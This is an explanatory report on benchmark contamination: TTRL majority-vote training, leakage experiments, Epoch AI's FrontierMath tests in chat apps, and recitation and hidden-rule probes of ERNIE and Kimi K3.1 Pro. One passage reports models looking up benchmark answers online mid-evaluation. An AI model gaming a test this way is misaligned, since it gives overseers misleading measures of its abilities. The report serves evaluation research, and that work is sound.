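ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary. On SQuAD, training on the text alone produced about 30% of the gain from training on text, prompt and answer together. On the news summaries it produced about half, but this figure is uncertain because the uncontaminated model's scores varied so much between runs.

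The results for the other two tests are hard to interpret because the models scored so poorly. Always guessing the more common label would score about 56% on SST-2, and random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. None of the three versions reached either figure, so the apparent advantage of text alone on SST-2 is not good evidence that answers are unnecessary.

Neither contaminated version matches a typical chat message. The text-only version left out the evaluation prompt, while researchers using ChatGPT usually send instructions with the question. The effect of such a message might fall between those of the two versions, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that combination.

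*Chasing Shadows* shows how much training on labelled test items can raise the score of a model that handles its task better. The researchers tuned CodeT5+, a model for computer code, to recognise functions with security flaws, using three datasets. Adding a fifth of the labelled test items to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose almost linearly as they added more.

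Simple memorisation would produce a similar pattern. If a model classifies half of the functions correctly, then learns the answers to a fifth of the test and does no better on the rest, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. *Chasing Shadows* did not repeat the experiment with unlabelled functions, so the results can't show how much of the gain depended on the labels. The model also went through the data ten times during training. The paper describes the results as an illustration, not as an estimate of the effect in other models.

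In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) chose 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and then tried to detect which ones it had been trained on. Their best overall method, which checks whether the model can reproduce the answer options, separated the two halves almost perfectly for three of four models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. It worked less well on MMLU. They measured how well such methods detect leaks and did not report how much the training raised the models' scores.

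### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can improve a great deal by training on test questions without any answers. The method used the model's most common answer to each question in place of the correct one. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning in the third stage of training InstructGPT.

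For each question, the model writes 64 replies, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one. The researchers then train the model on 32 of the replies. A reply gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 24 of the 64 replies to a maths problem give the answer 204, 15 give 180, and the rest are scattered. The program treats 204 as correct because it is the most common answer. If 204 is correct, training raises the model's chance of answering correctly on a single attempt from about 38% towards 100%. Nobody supplied the answer, but the model could already produce it some of the time. If the correct answer is 180, the same training reinforces the wrong answer, and the model's chance of answering correctly falls from about 23% towards zero.

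Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark's questions, then tested it on the same questions. The table shows some of the average single-attempt scores, in per cent. AIME 2024 has 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA-Diamond, before and after |
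|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0.0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

Test questions can therefore be harmful as training data even without their answers. Zuo and colleagues also trained models on test questions with the correct answers, and report that TTRL performed nearly as well. But the gains from TTRL varied widely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's science score fell slightly, and Mistral-Nemo, which initially solved almost none of the AIME problems, did not improve on them.

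Later papers explain some of these limits. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer is not always correct, especially in complex reasoning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and takes a growing share of the votes in later rounds. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify errors when no answer has a clear lead. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacked a formal account of when these self-made labels are reliable.

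When Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores also rose substantially on the others, which they took as a sign that the model was not just overfitting to particular questions. This makes such training hard to detect by comparing the model's scores with those on a second, unseen set of questions. If training on the pharmacologist's old exam also improved the model's answers to a new one, the two scores might be about equal, and the gain on the old exam would partly reflect a real improvement.

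A provider could run this procedure on logged questions, because it needs no annotators or answer keys. But Zuo and colleagues used open models and public benchmarks, so their results are not evidence that any provider runs it on chats. Their procedure was also far more intensive than a single encounter with a question, with 80 training episodes for AIME. If each episode was one pass through the problems, the model wrote 5,120 replies to every problem and trained on 2,560 of them.

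### How quickly the effect of a leaked item fades

Training on other text can erase what a model learned from a test item. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered questions and correct answers from seven benchmarks through the training data, repeating some questions 4 times, some 12 times and some up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 other questions out of the data for comparison.

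Their largest model correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those it had seen 4 times, 82% of those seen 12 times and 95% of those seen 144 times. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores on three of their four tests began to fall after about ten repetitions. But their models scored close to chance on two of those tests, so the larger and more consistent effects in the later study are probably a better guide.

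Bordt and colleagues estimated from their results for four repetitions that a single labelled exposure might raise a 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by as much as 3 percentage points. In preliminary runs with a single exposure, they often saw differences of one or two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

These models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the developers of the Chinchilla model. Many recent models train on at least ten times as much. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues added the questions early in a small model's training and then continued with clean text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the advantage had disappeared even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

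OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, showed similar forgetting. Including the questions four times partway through training raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After another 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and again found substantial forgetting. A statistically significant effect remained for questions repeated 144 times, but the paper suggests that this may be because these questions were easier or otherwise different from the comparison group.

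Both studies used labelled items, so neither measured how quickly a model forgets a question it was trained on without an answer. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training, stronger even than for those near the end. If researchers keep pasting the same popular benchmark into chats and the provider keeps training on those chats, the model could be trained on the questions again before it has forgotten them.

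### From the experiments to a chat log

In most of these experiments, researchers repeated a small test set many times, whereas a provider may never select a particular exam. Suppose the provider picks one million conversations at random from ten billion, so each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. If the pharmacologist entered her 200 questions in separate chats, the provider would have about a 2% chance of selecting at least one. If she entered them all in one chat, the chance would be only 0.01%, but selecting that chat would give the provider the whole exam.

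Providers might prefer difficult questions, or questions whose answers are easy to check, instead of choosing at random. Exam questions are often both. Providers might also remove anything that looks like a benchmark.

Repetition is more plausible once the provider has selected a question. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its annotators' replies for 16 passes, more than the 12 repetitions that had a large effect on Bordt and colleagues' models. This training came after pretraining, so no long run of new web text followed to erase the effect, though OpenAI did mix some pretraining data into the final stage, which may have weakened that effect. The largest InstructGPT model was also much bigger, with 175 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch.

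The number of selected questions limits how far memorisation can raise a score. For memorisation alone to explain the rise from 120 to 160 correct answers on the pharmacologist's 200-question exam, the provider would have had to select at least 40 questions that the first model got wrong, and the successor would have had to learn the correct answers to all of them. The pharmacologist sent no answers, so they would have had to come from annotators or the model's own attempts. Training like TTRL could produce the same rise from fewer questions, because it can also improve answers to questions outside the training set, but it would then probably raise the successor's score on a new exam too.

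## Epoch AI's 2025 tests of FrontierMath in consumer web apps

Researchers kept testing models in chat windows after providers opened their APIs, partly because providers first sold some of their strongest products only in an app. In early October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy were available only this way. All three use an unusually large amount of computing power on each question. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on a task in parallel and then compare results.

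Outsiders who wanted to test these products could either use the app or wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used the apps. This was riskier for Epoch than for most testers because its own benchmark, FrontierMath, was almost entirely private.

### The benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by mathematicians. In 2025 it had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 ranged from advanced undergraduate work to early research, and the 50 in Tier 4 can take experts weeks to solve. The answers are short, usually an integer or an exact expression, so a program can check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation had published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, leaving 290 private in the lower tiers and 48 in Tier 4.

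To help keep the private problems off the web, Epoch AI blocks bots from the records of test runs on its benchmarking site, and for FrontierMath it shows only the models' work on public problems. Epoch is also bound by a contract with OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it may evaluate any company's model on the 300 problems OpenAI commissioned, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Letting Google or xAI train on them would be hard to reconcile with that restriction.

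Epoch had already sent private problems to Google and xAI when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 through their APIs, but the apps had different data terms from the APIs.

### Deep Think on the full benchmark

Google commissioned the Deep Think evaluation, and Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that four employees entered all 350 problems into the Gemini app over several days. The prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning and then give its answer as a short Python function. They sent no follow-up messages. Epoch had developed the prompt on public problems to avoid exposing private ones during trial and error.

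For each problem, the evaluator saved the full reply, the code, and a screenshot showing that Deep Think was switched on, which a colleague then checked. If the app didn't respond, the evaluator tried again, up to ten times. Nine problems never got a reply. Deep Think could run code and search the web inside the app. Epoch allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and looking up mathematical papers is a legitimate way to solve them.

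A program graded most of the answers, but 19 replies had formatting faults, such as missing or duplicated code. Epoch checked these by hand and found the right answer in nine. It counted those nine as correct because it had required the Python format only for its own convenience. Deep Think's final scores on the private problems were 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Without the hand corrections, they would have been about 26% and 8%.

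### Three products on Tier 4

The same month, Epoch compared Deep Think, GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy on the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch used a simple prompt in the web apps and graded the results by hand. All three products had web search and could run code. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%), one more than Deep Think, and Grok 4 Heavy came last. Epoch noted that GPT-5 Pro's lead over Deep Think was not statistically significant.

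OpenAI added GPT-5 Pro to its API around the time of the test, and Epoch ran the problems again through the API with its usual software. The model again solved six problems, four of them the same as before, for a total of eight across the two runs. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grading program and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more Tier 4 problem, but did not specify which run this affected.

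By 12 September 2026, Epoch regarded Tier 4 as saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. That score is not directly comparable with the 2025 scores because Epoch had since corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

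### What Epoch disclosed about its data settings

Epoch AI says it did all the work for the Deep Think evaluation "with Gemini set not to store data or use conversations to train models". If so, the 350 problems were not exposed. The description matches the Gemini app with "Keep Activity" turned off.

Epoch doesn't name the privacy setting or the type of account, describe any agreement with Google about the data, or say whether the evaluators rated any replies, which could have let Google train on those chats. The screenshots were meant to prove that the evaluators had selected the right model, and Epoch doesn't mention any check of the privacy setting. Readers therefore have to trust Epoch's statement about the opt-out, as they would with almost any opt-out.

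Epoch AI's post on the three-way comparison gives no information about account types, training settings, temporary chats or data agreements. Deep Think's result in the comparison matches the five Tier 4 problems it had solved in the full evaluation. If Epoch reused that run, the earlier statement applies to it. Exposure through GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy depends on the accounts and settings used, so it cannot be determined. Epoch may well have taken precautions in those apps, as it had with Gemini, but this is a guess.

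Epoch used the ChatGPT website again in January 2026, this time to test GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that did have an API. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch ran into timeouts with the API, so it entered the Tier 4 problems by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* also reports that Epoch used the website. Neither account covers the data settings.

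| Product and app | Private problems sent | Score | Data settings disclosed | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, Gemini app (October 2025) | 338 | 29% on Tiers 1–3, 10% on Tier 4 | No storage, no training | No, according to Epoch |
| GPT-5 Pro, ChatGPT (October 2025) | 48 | 13% | None | Cannot be determined |
| Grok 4 Heavy, Grok web app (October 2025) | 48 | Lowest of the three | None | Cannot be determined |
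| GPT-5.2 Pro, ChatGPT (January 2026) | 48 | 31% | None | Cannot be determined |

The Decoder reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on FrontierMath materials, but it is unclear whether this covers problems that Epoch's own staff typed into ChatGPT. For an earlier test of the standard Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed that it had received payment from xAI and had not signed a non-disclosure agreement. That test used the API, and the disclosure doesn't address training.

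The missing settings also affect how to read a later contamination check. Epoch withholds 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of those 20 and five of the other 28, and Epoch concluded there was no evidence of overfitting. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether OpenAI's copy of the 28 problems helped the model, but it can't rule out an effect from chat logs, because Epoch had typed all 48 problems into ChatGPT three months earlier.

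The higher score on the withheld problems is not a sign of such an effect either, because GPT-5 Pro had already done better on them in October, before any later model could have learned from that month's test. Across its two runs, it solved five of the 20 withheld problems and three of the other 28. The withheld problems may be easier for these models.

### Was it worth the risk?

The main argument for testing in the apps is that people were already using these products and, without outside tests, would have had only the providers' claims about them. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI announced earlier in 2025 had scored 62% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition in which entrants write full proofs. xAI graded the model's proofs itself. MathArena, which tests models on new competitions and has independent judges grade the proofs, could not test Grok 4 Heavy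 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad because the product had no API, so it tested the standard Grok 4 instead.

Epoch's app tests produced information that API tests had not. Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem that no other developer's model had solved, but its lead on Tiers 1–3 was brief. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (17 October 2025) reports that GPT-5 also reached 29% on those tiers through the API, once Epoch let it use ten times as many tokens as usual.

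A late score can still be useful, but nobody can make a problem private again after a provider has trained on it. Problems are also slow to replace. According to 量子位, the mathematicians who wrote most of Tier 4 each did several weeks of research to produce a problem. Epoch had good reason at the time to expect the problems to stay useful for long, since it had written that some might remain unsolved for decades. But Tier 4 lasted about 14 months. If Epoch had known this, it could have justified taking more risk with the problems, because they would soon lose most of their value anyway.

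Any one leak would probably also have done limited harm. Epoch's prompts contained no answers, and in 2025 these products failed on about nine in ten Tier 4 problems, so their replies would have been poor training data. The lower tiers were more vulnerable because the models could already solve more of those problems.

Chat exposure is also unlikely to explain most of the later rise in Tier 4 scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% on the corrected set, although none of the tests described here used Claude's app.

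### Ways to protect private problems, and their costs

Opting out is the easiest protection and the one Epoch reports using for Deep Think. The evaluators gave up their saved chat history to do it. Because four people entered problems, the setting had to be right on every account they used before the first question.

With a business account, testers don't have to rely on each person's settings. But the organisation has to pay for the accounts, and the plan has to include the product they are testing.

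A more cautious tester could send only a random sample of the private problems through the app and treat those problems as exposed from then on. This limits the damage if the settings fail, but makes the score less precise. For a model that solves about 13% of Tier 4, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 5 percentage points with 48 problems and nearly 10 with 12. GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think scored only about two points apart, a gap too small to be meaningful even with all 48. Sampling works better on the lower tiers, where a score of 29% has a standard error of about 2.7 points with 290 problems and 4.5 with 100.

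Epoch AI accepted a similar loss of precision to protect its problems from another developer, DeepSeek. "For data security", it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, a separate company that could host the model because DeepSeek had released the weights. The service produced so many errors that Epoch cut the test to 100 random problems from Tiers 1–3. No outside company could have hosted the three app-only products from Google, OpenAI and xAI in this way.

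GPT-5 Pro got an API almost immediately and scored 13% through it, the same as in the app, so Epoch would have lost little by waiting. Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy had no API that Epoch could use, so waiting would have left it without results for them. Some APIs, such as Google's unpaid tier, don't protect the questions either. API results can also differ from the app's, because Epoch's usual software supplies its own Python tool and instructions, while the apps come with web search.

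Testers who don't want to wait can try to approximate the product. xAI suggested to Epoch AI that running the standard Grok 4 several times through the API and taking the best solution would come close to Grok 4 Heavy. For the Olympiad, MathArena similarly generated 32 solutions to each problem, had the model compare them in pairs until one was left, and sent that one to human judges. Both methods avoid the app, but the resulting scores are for a substitute rather than the product people use.

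The provider can also run the test itself. OpenAI conducted 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, and Epoch AI graded them. This was practical because OpenAI already had many of the problems. Google or xAI would have needed a copy of the benchmark, which Epoch could not share without OpenAI's permission. Outsiders would also have had to trust either company to run the test fairly.

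Giving outside testers early access avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI reports in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that it evaluated the model before its release. As a condition of such an arrangement, testers could ask the provider to promise in writing not to train on the questions. But the provider decides who gets early access, and it could refuse testers whose results it expects to dislike. Anyone with a subscription can test a product in its app without asking the provider.

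## Recall of test sets in 2026 models, and why it does not identify the route

Epoch's comparison of scores could not rule out an effect from its own chats. Outsiders can also question a finished model for signs that it has seen particular test items. In November 2026, researchers reported unusually clear signs of this in some open models. But such signs seldom reveal where the developer got the items, and a model trained on questions from chat logs may show none.

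### Four ways to test a finished model

The most direct test is to ask the model for a dataset or one of its items by name, without supplying any of the text, and compare the reply with the original. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an OpenAI audit of a coding benchmark found that leading models could reproduce details of the solutions word for word from a task's identifier alone. The test works only if the model has learned the name along with the text, so it can't be used for the pharmacologist's unpublished exam, which has no name that a model could have learned.

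A tester can also show the model part of an item and ask for the rest. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that check chip designs, hid two passages in each of 60 task specifications. Four models were asked to fill in the same 120 gaps, each in a separate session, and a reply counted only if it matched the hidden text exactly, including capital letters. The models recovered few of the passages, and the researchers took this as evidence that the risk of contamination was low. But a model that had retained the substance of a specification but not its wording would also have failed.

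A model can also fill the gap correctly without having seen the question. If the tester hides "azithromycin" in the pharmacologist's simvastatin question, a model that knows pharmacology might supply it because it is an obvious drug to compare with clarithromycin. An arbitrary detail, such as a patient's occupation, is a better detail to hide. The tester also has to send the rest of the question to the provider, so running this test in a chat window with training turned on would expose most of it.

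Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. One common clue is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is low for familiar text, but it is also low for commonplace text the model has never seen. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier perplexity test for programming benchmarks was right only about 40–50% of the time, no better than chance.

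In their own method, the researchers first train a second model, called a shadow model, on half of a set of benchmark problems with the solutions. They then ask it to solve all the problems and compare its programs for the two halves by how closely each resembles the reference solution, how many checks it passes and how predictable its text was to the shadow model. They train a classifier on these differences and apply it to programs written by the model they suspect.

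The classifier identified more than 65% of 108 problems known to be in the training data of StarCoder-7B, an open code model. All 108 had leaked, so this figure doesn't measure how often the method wrongly flags a clean item. That error rate matters a lot when few items have leaked. Suppose a provider trained on two of the pharmacologist's 200 questions, and a classifier catches 65% of leaked items but also flags 10% of clean ones. It would flag about 21 questions, of which probably only one or two had leaked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes such outside tests as noisy and contested.

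Comparing scores on old and fresh items doesn't require the model to recite anything. The survey cites GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the school maths benchmark GSM8K, on which the accuracy of some models was up to 8% lower. But it is difficult to make the fresh items equally hard. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar comparison using MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. But the two models lost similar amounts, so the changed tasks could simply be harder. Even overfitting wouldn't prove contamination, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks without using the benchmark's own.

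Web search can spoil any of these tests, because a model that finds an item during the test can look as if it remembered it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. Angulo and colleagues treat contamination acquired during a run as a separate type, which nobody can rule out when a benchmark is released.

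| Test | What the tester needs | Does it work on closed models? | Could it detect a question used in training without its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the dataset by name | A name or identifier the model could have learned | Yes | Unlikely, unless the researcher's messages named the dataset |
| Complete a half-shown item | The exact text of the item | Yes | Perhaps, if the model learned to predict the question's text |
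| Membership inference by Zhao and colleagues' method | Reference solutions, a second model to train, and the probabilities the suspected model gave to its own words | Only if the API returns those probabilities, as some from OpenAI and Google do | Unclear, because the shadow model learns from questions with solutions |
| Compare old and fresh items | New items of equal difficulty | Yes | Yes, if training raised the score on the old items more |

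### Test questions recited by base models

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether models would recite benchmark items without being asked. The researchers used four open base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. They gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by one test question. Because a base model has learned to continue text, it may write more questions in the same format after its answer. Evaluators normally stop the model after its answer, but the researchers removed the stop signals and let it write up to a fixed length.

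They then compared the extra questions with the rest of the benchmark's test set, leaving out anything that had appeared in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the model had written the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. The comparison ignored capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases did not count. For a HumanEval problem, the model had to write the benchmark's own reference solution; other working programs did not count.

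In one run, the researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base problem 66 from HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their reference solutions, including the original misspelling "examble". After a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it wrote 15 more in test-set order, and 14 of them matched completely.

The researchers repeated this for 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items each model recited on four of them, and its average score across all 20 before and after the researchers marked every recited item as wrong. They call the lower average the "Anti-Hack" score.

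| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack average | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

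ERNIE drops from first place to last. It is very hard to explain how a model could produce 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, each with its reference solution, without having trained on them.

Not every match is evidence of contamination. The WinoGrande benchmark pairs sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often work out the other, and all four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test set. The researchers warn against reading these matches as leaks, but they still mark them as wrong in the Anti-Hack score. WinoGrande alone accounts for about a third of the small losses for the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

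### How much the recited items raised the score

ERNIE's average fell by 16.6 points under the Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for a recited item even if the model could have solved it unaided. The drop may therefore overstate how much contamination had raised the average. The researchers describe the score as a conservative measure, and on HumanEval ERNIE can score at most 3.7% under it.

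The published figures also show how often ERNIE was right on the items it had recited and on the rest of the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correct on recited items | Correct on the others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 422 of 427 (99%) | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| GSM8K | about 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 118 of 155 (76%) | 147 of 293 (50%) |

The gap is largest on GPQA-Main. ERNIE scored 50% on the questions it did not recite, close to the other three models' overall scores of 47.5% to 50.9%. If the recited and unrecited questions were equally hard, contamination would have raised ERNIE's GPQA-Main score by about nine points. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives a gain of only one or two points, although the Anti-Hack score there falls by 84 points. These estimates would be too low if ERNIE had also trained on some of the questions it didn't recite.

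The strict matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ adds more code tests to the HumanEval problems, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of the items met the strict rule, so its Anti-Hack score for that benchmark stayed high. If reciting the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average across the 20 benchmarks falls further, to 60.93.

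### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines a finished agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent receives written instructions, and the evaluator then checks its work with tests the agent has not seen.

*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. If the instructions ask for a program that reads all valid JSON files, a hidden test may use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. If the instructions mention only JSON and CSV but the tests also require YAML, support for YAML is a hidden requirement, which the agent could not have known from the instructions. *Relic* regards such requirements as a fault in a benchmark, but they help detect contamination because an agent that states one has either guessed it or learned it somewhere else.

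Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported on 3 November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule. Their report had not passed peer review, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test with one attempt at each task and found a similar difference.

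| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| The researchers ask the model to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It could have guessed some of these, because music textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice. A second example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task on beta radiation in food, the model had a physical reason to make an extra correction but left it out because it believed its instructions prohibited it. The instructions did not mention the correction, and the model's answer passed the hidden test.

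An automatic judge produced the counts, and some of the cases it flagged may be lucky guesses or judging errors. That could explain the six tasks flagged for Kimi K3 when the researchers asked for its instructions. But the same judge assessed both models, so its errors probably don't explain the whole difference.

### From a recited item to its source

ERNIE's output suggests that its training data included copies of benchmark files. It wrote the items in test-set order, with the answer options and the reference answers, which researchers usually leave out of chat prompts. It also recited nearly all of the questions that HumanEval+ shares with HumanEval, but mostly with HumanEval's solutions, so it probably learned them from a copy of the HumanEval file.

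A chat log could contain the same material if a user had uploaded the whole file or pasted in a long run of solved items, but a single upload probably wouldn't leave such a complete trace across several benchmarks. It's much harder to tell how the files got into the training data, because the model could produce the same output whether a web crawl picked them up by accident or someone added them deliberately.

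Ordinary chat testing is also unlikely to expose hidden tests, because evaluators run them after the agent has finished and don't put them in the prompt. Copied task files are a more likely source. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* for version 2.0 describes the benchmark as publicly available and reports that agents had found solutions on the internet.

According to IT之家's news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 further large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Given the difference between the two models, the newer one probably learned the rules during that stage. If Moonshot included the benchmark's tasks in this training and scored attempts with the hidden tests, the model could have learned the rules from its rewards without reading the tests. There is no direct evidence that Moonshot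 did this.

The model might also have learned the rules from another company's model. *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026), a Russian news article, relays a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on replies from GPT-6 Astra. If the report is correct and GPT-6 Astra had learned some of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro could have learned them from those replies. Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra has learned these rules.

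Models could also learn hidden tests from conversations. If a developer asks an AI coding tool to repair a broken benchmark task, the tool may read the test files as it works, and the terms may allow the provider to train on that session. This differs from a researcher typing questions into a chat window, but researchers might not be able to tell from a later model's behaviour whether it learned the tests from such a session or from a copied file.

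### Why a negative test does not clear a model

Questions from a chat log may affect a model even if it cannot recite their text. If a model recited an input-only item with an earlier chatbot's wrong reply, the strict rule in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would not count the item as leaked.

Counting recited questions without their answers would catch more of these cases, but it wouldn't show that they came from chats. ERNIE wrote out 25.4% of the questions in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but met the strict rule on only 9.2%. The difference could come from web pages that printed only the question, other versions of the dataset, or small errors in the recited reference code.

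The training method also affects what a model can recite. A model pretrained on the pharmacologist's exam might be able to write out her questions. Reinforcement learning rewards only the replies, so a provider could train on the exam this way and get a model that answers her questions better but can't recite them. With a method like TTRL, the gain might carry over to a fresh exam, so comparing scores on the two exams might not reveal the training either.

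The researchers warn that a result of zero means only that their probe found no match, which does not rule out test questions in the training data. For example, none of the four models recited a complete item from MATH-500, but ERNIE wrote out 2% of the benchmark's questions without the reference answers.

Closed models are harder to check because the continuation test requires a base model and control over when it stops writing. Providers usually offer only the tuned version, which ends its reply after answering. A tester can still ask for items by name or hide part of a question, but the model may refuse to recite text it could reproduce. The clearest results from 2026 therefore come from models with released weights. These results don't show whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has learned from test questions in chats.

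### Marking questions before sending them

Researchers could make the route traceable by planning ahead. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that the cybersecurity firm Dragos did something similar to find out who was opening private data sent to AI services. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing secret web links and test login details, then watched for anyone trying to use them. Links sent through several services were opened two to three days later, but only when the service had forwarded the request to the cloud of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. MiniMax replied that its security system had collected the links and opened some to check for threats. The experiment traced access to the data but did not test whether models were trained on it.

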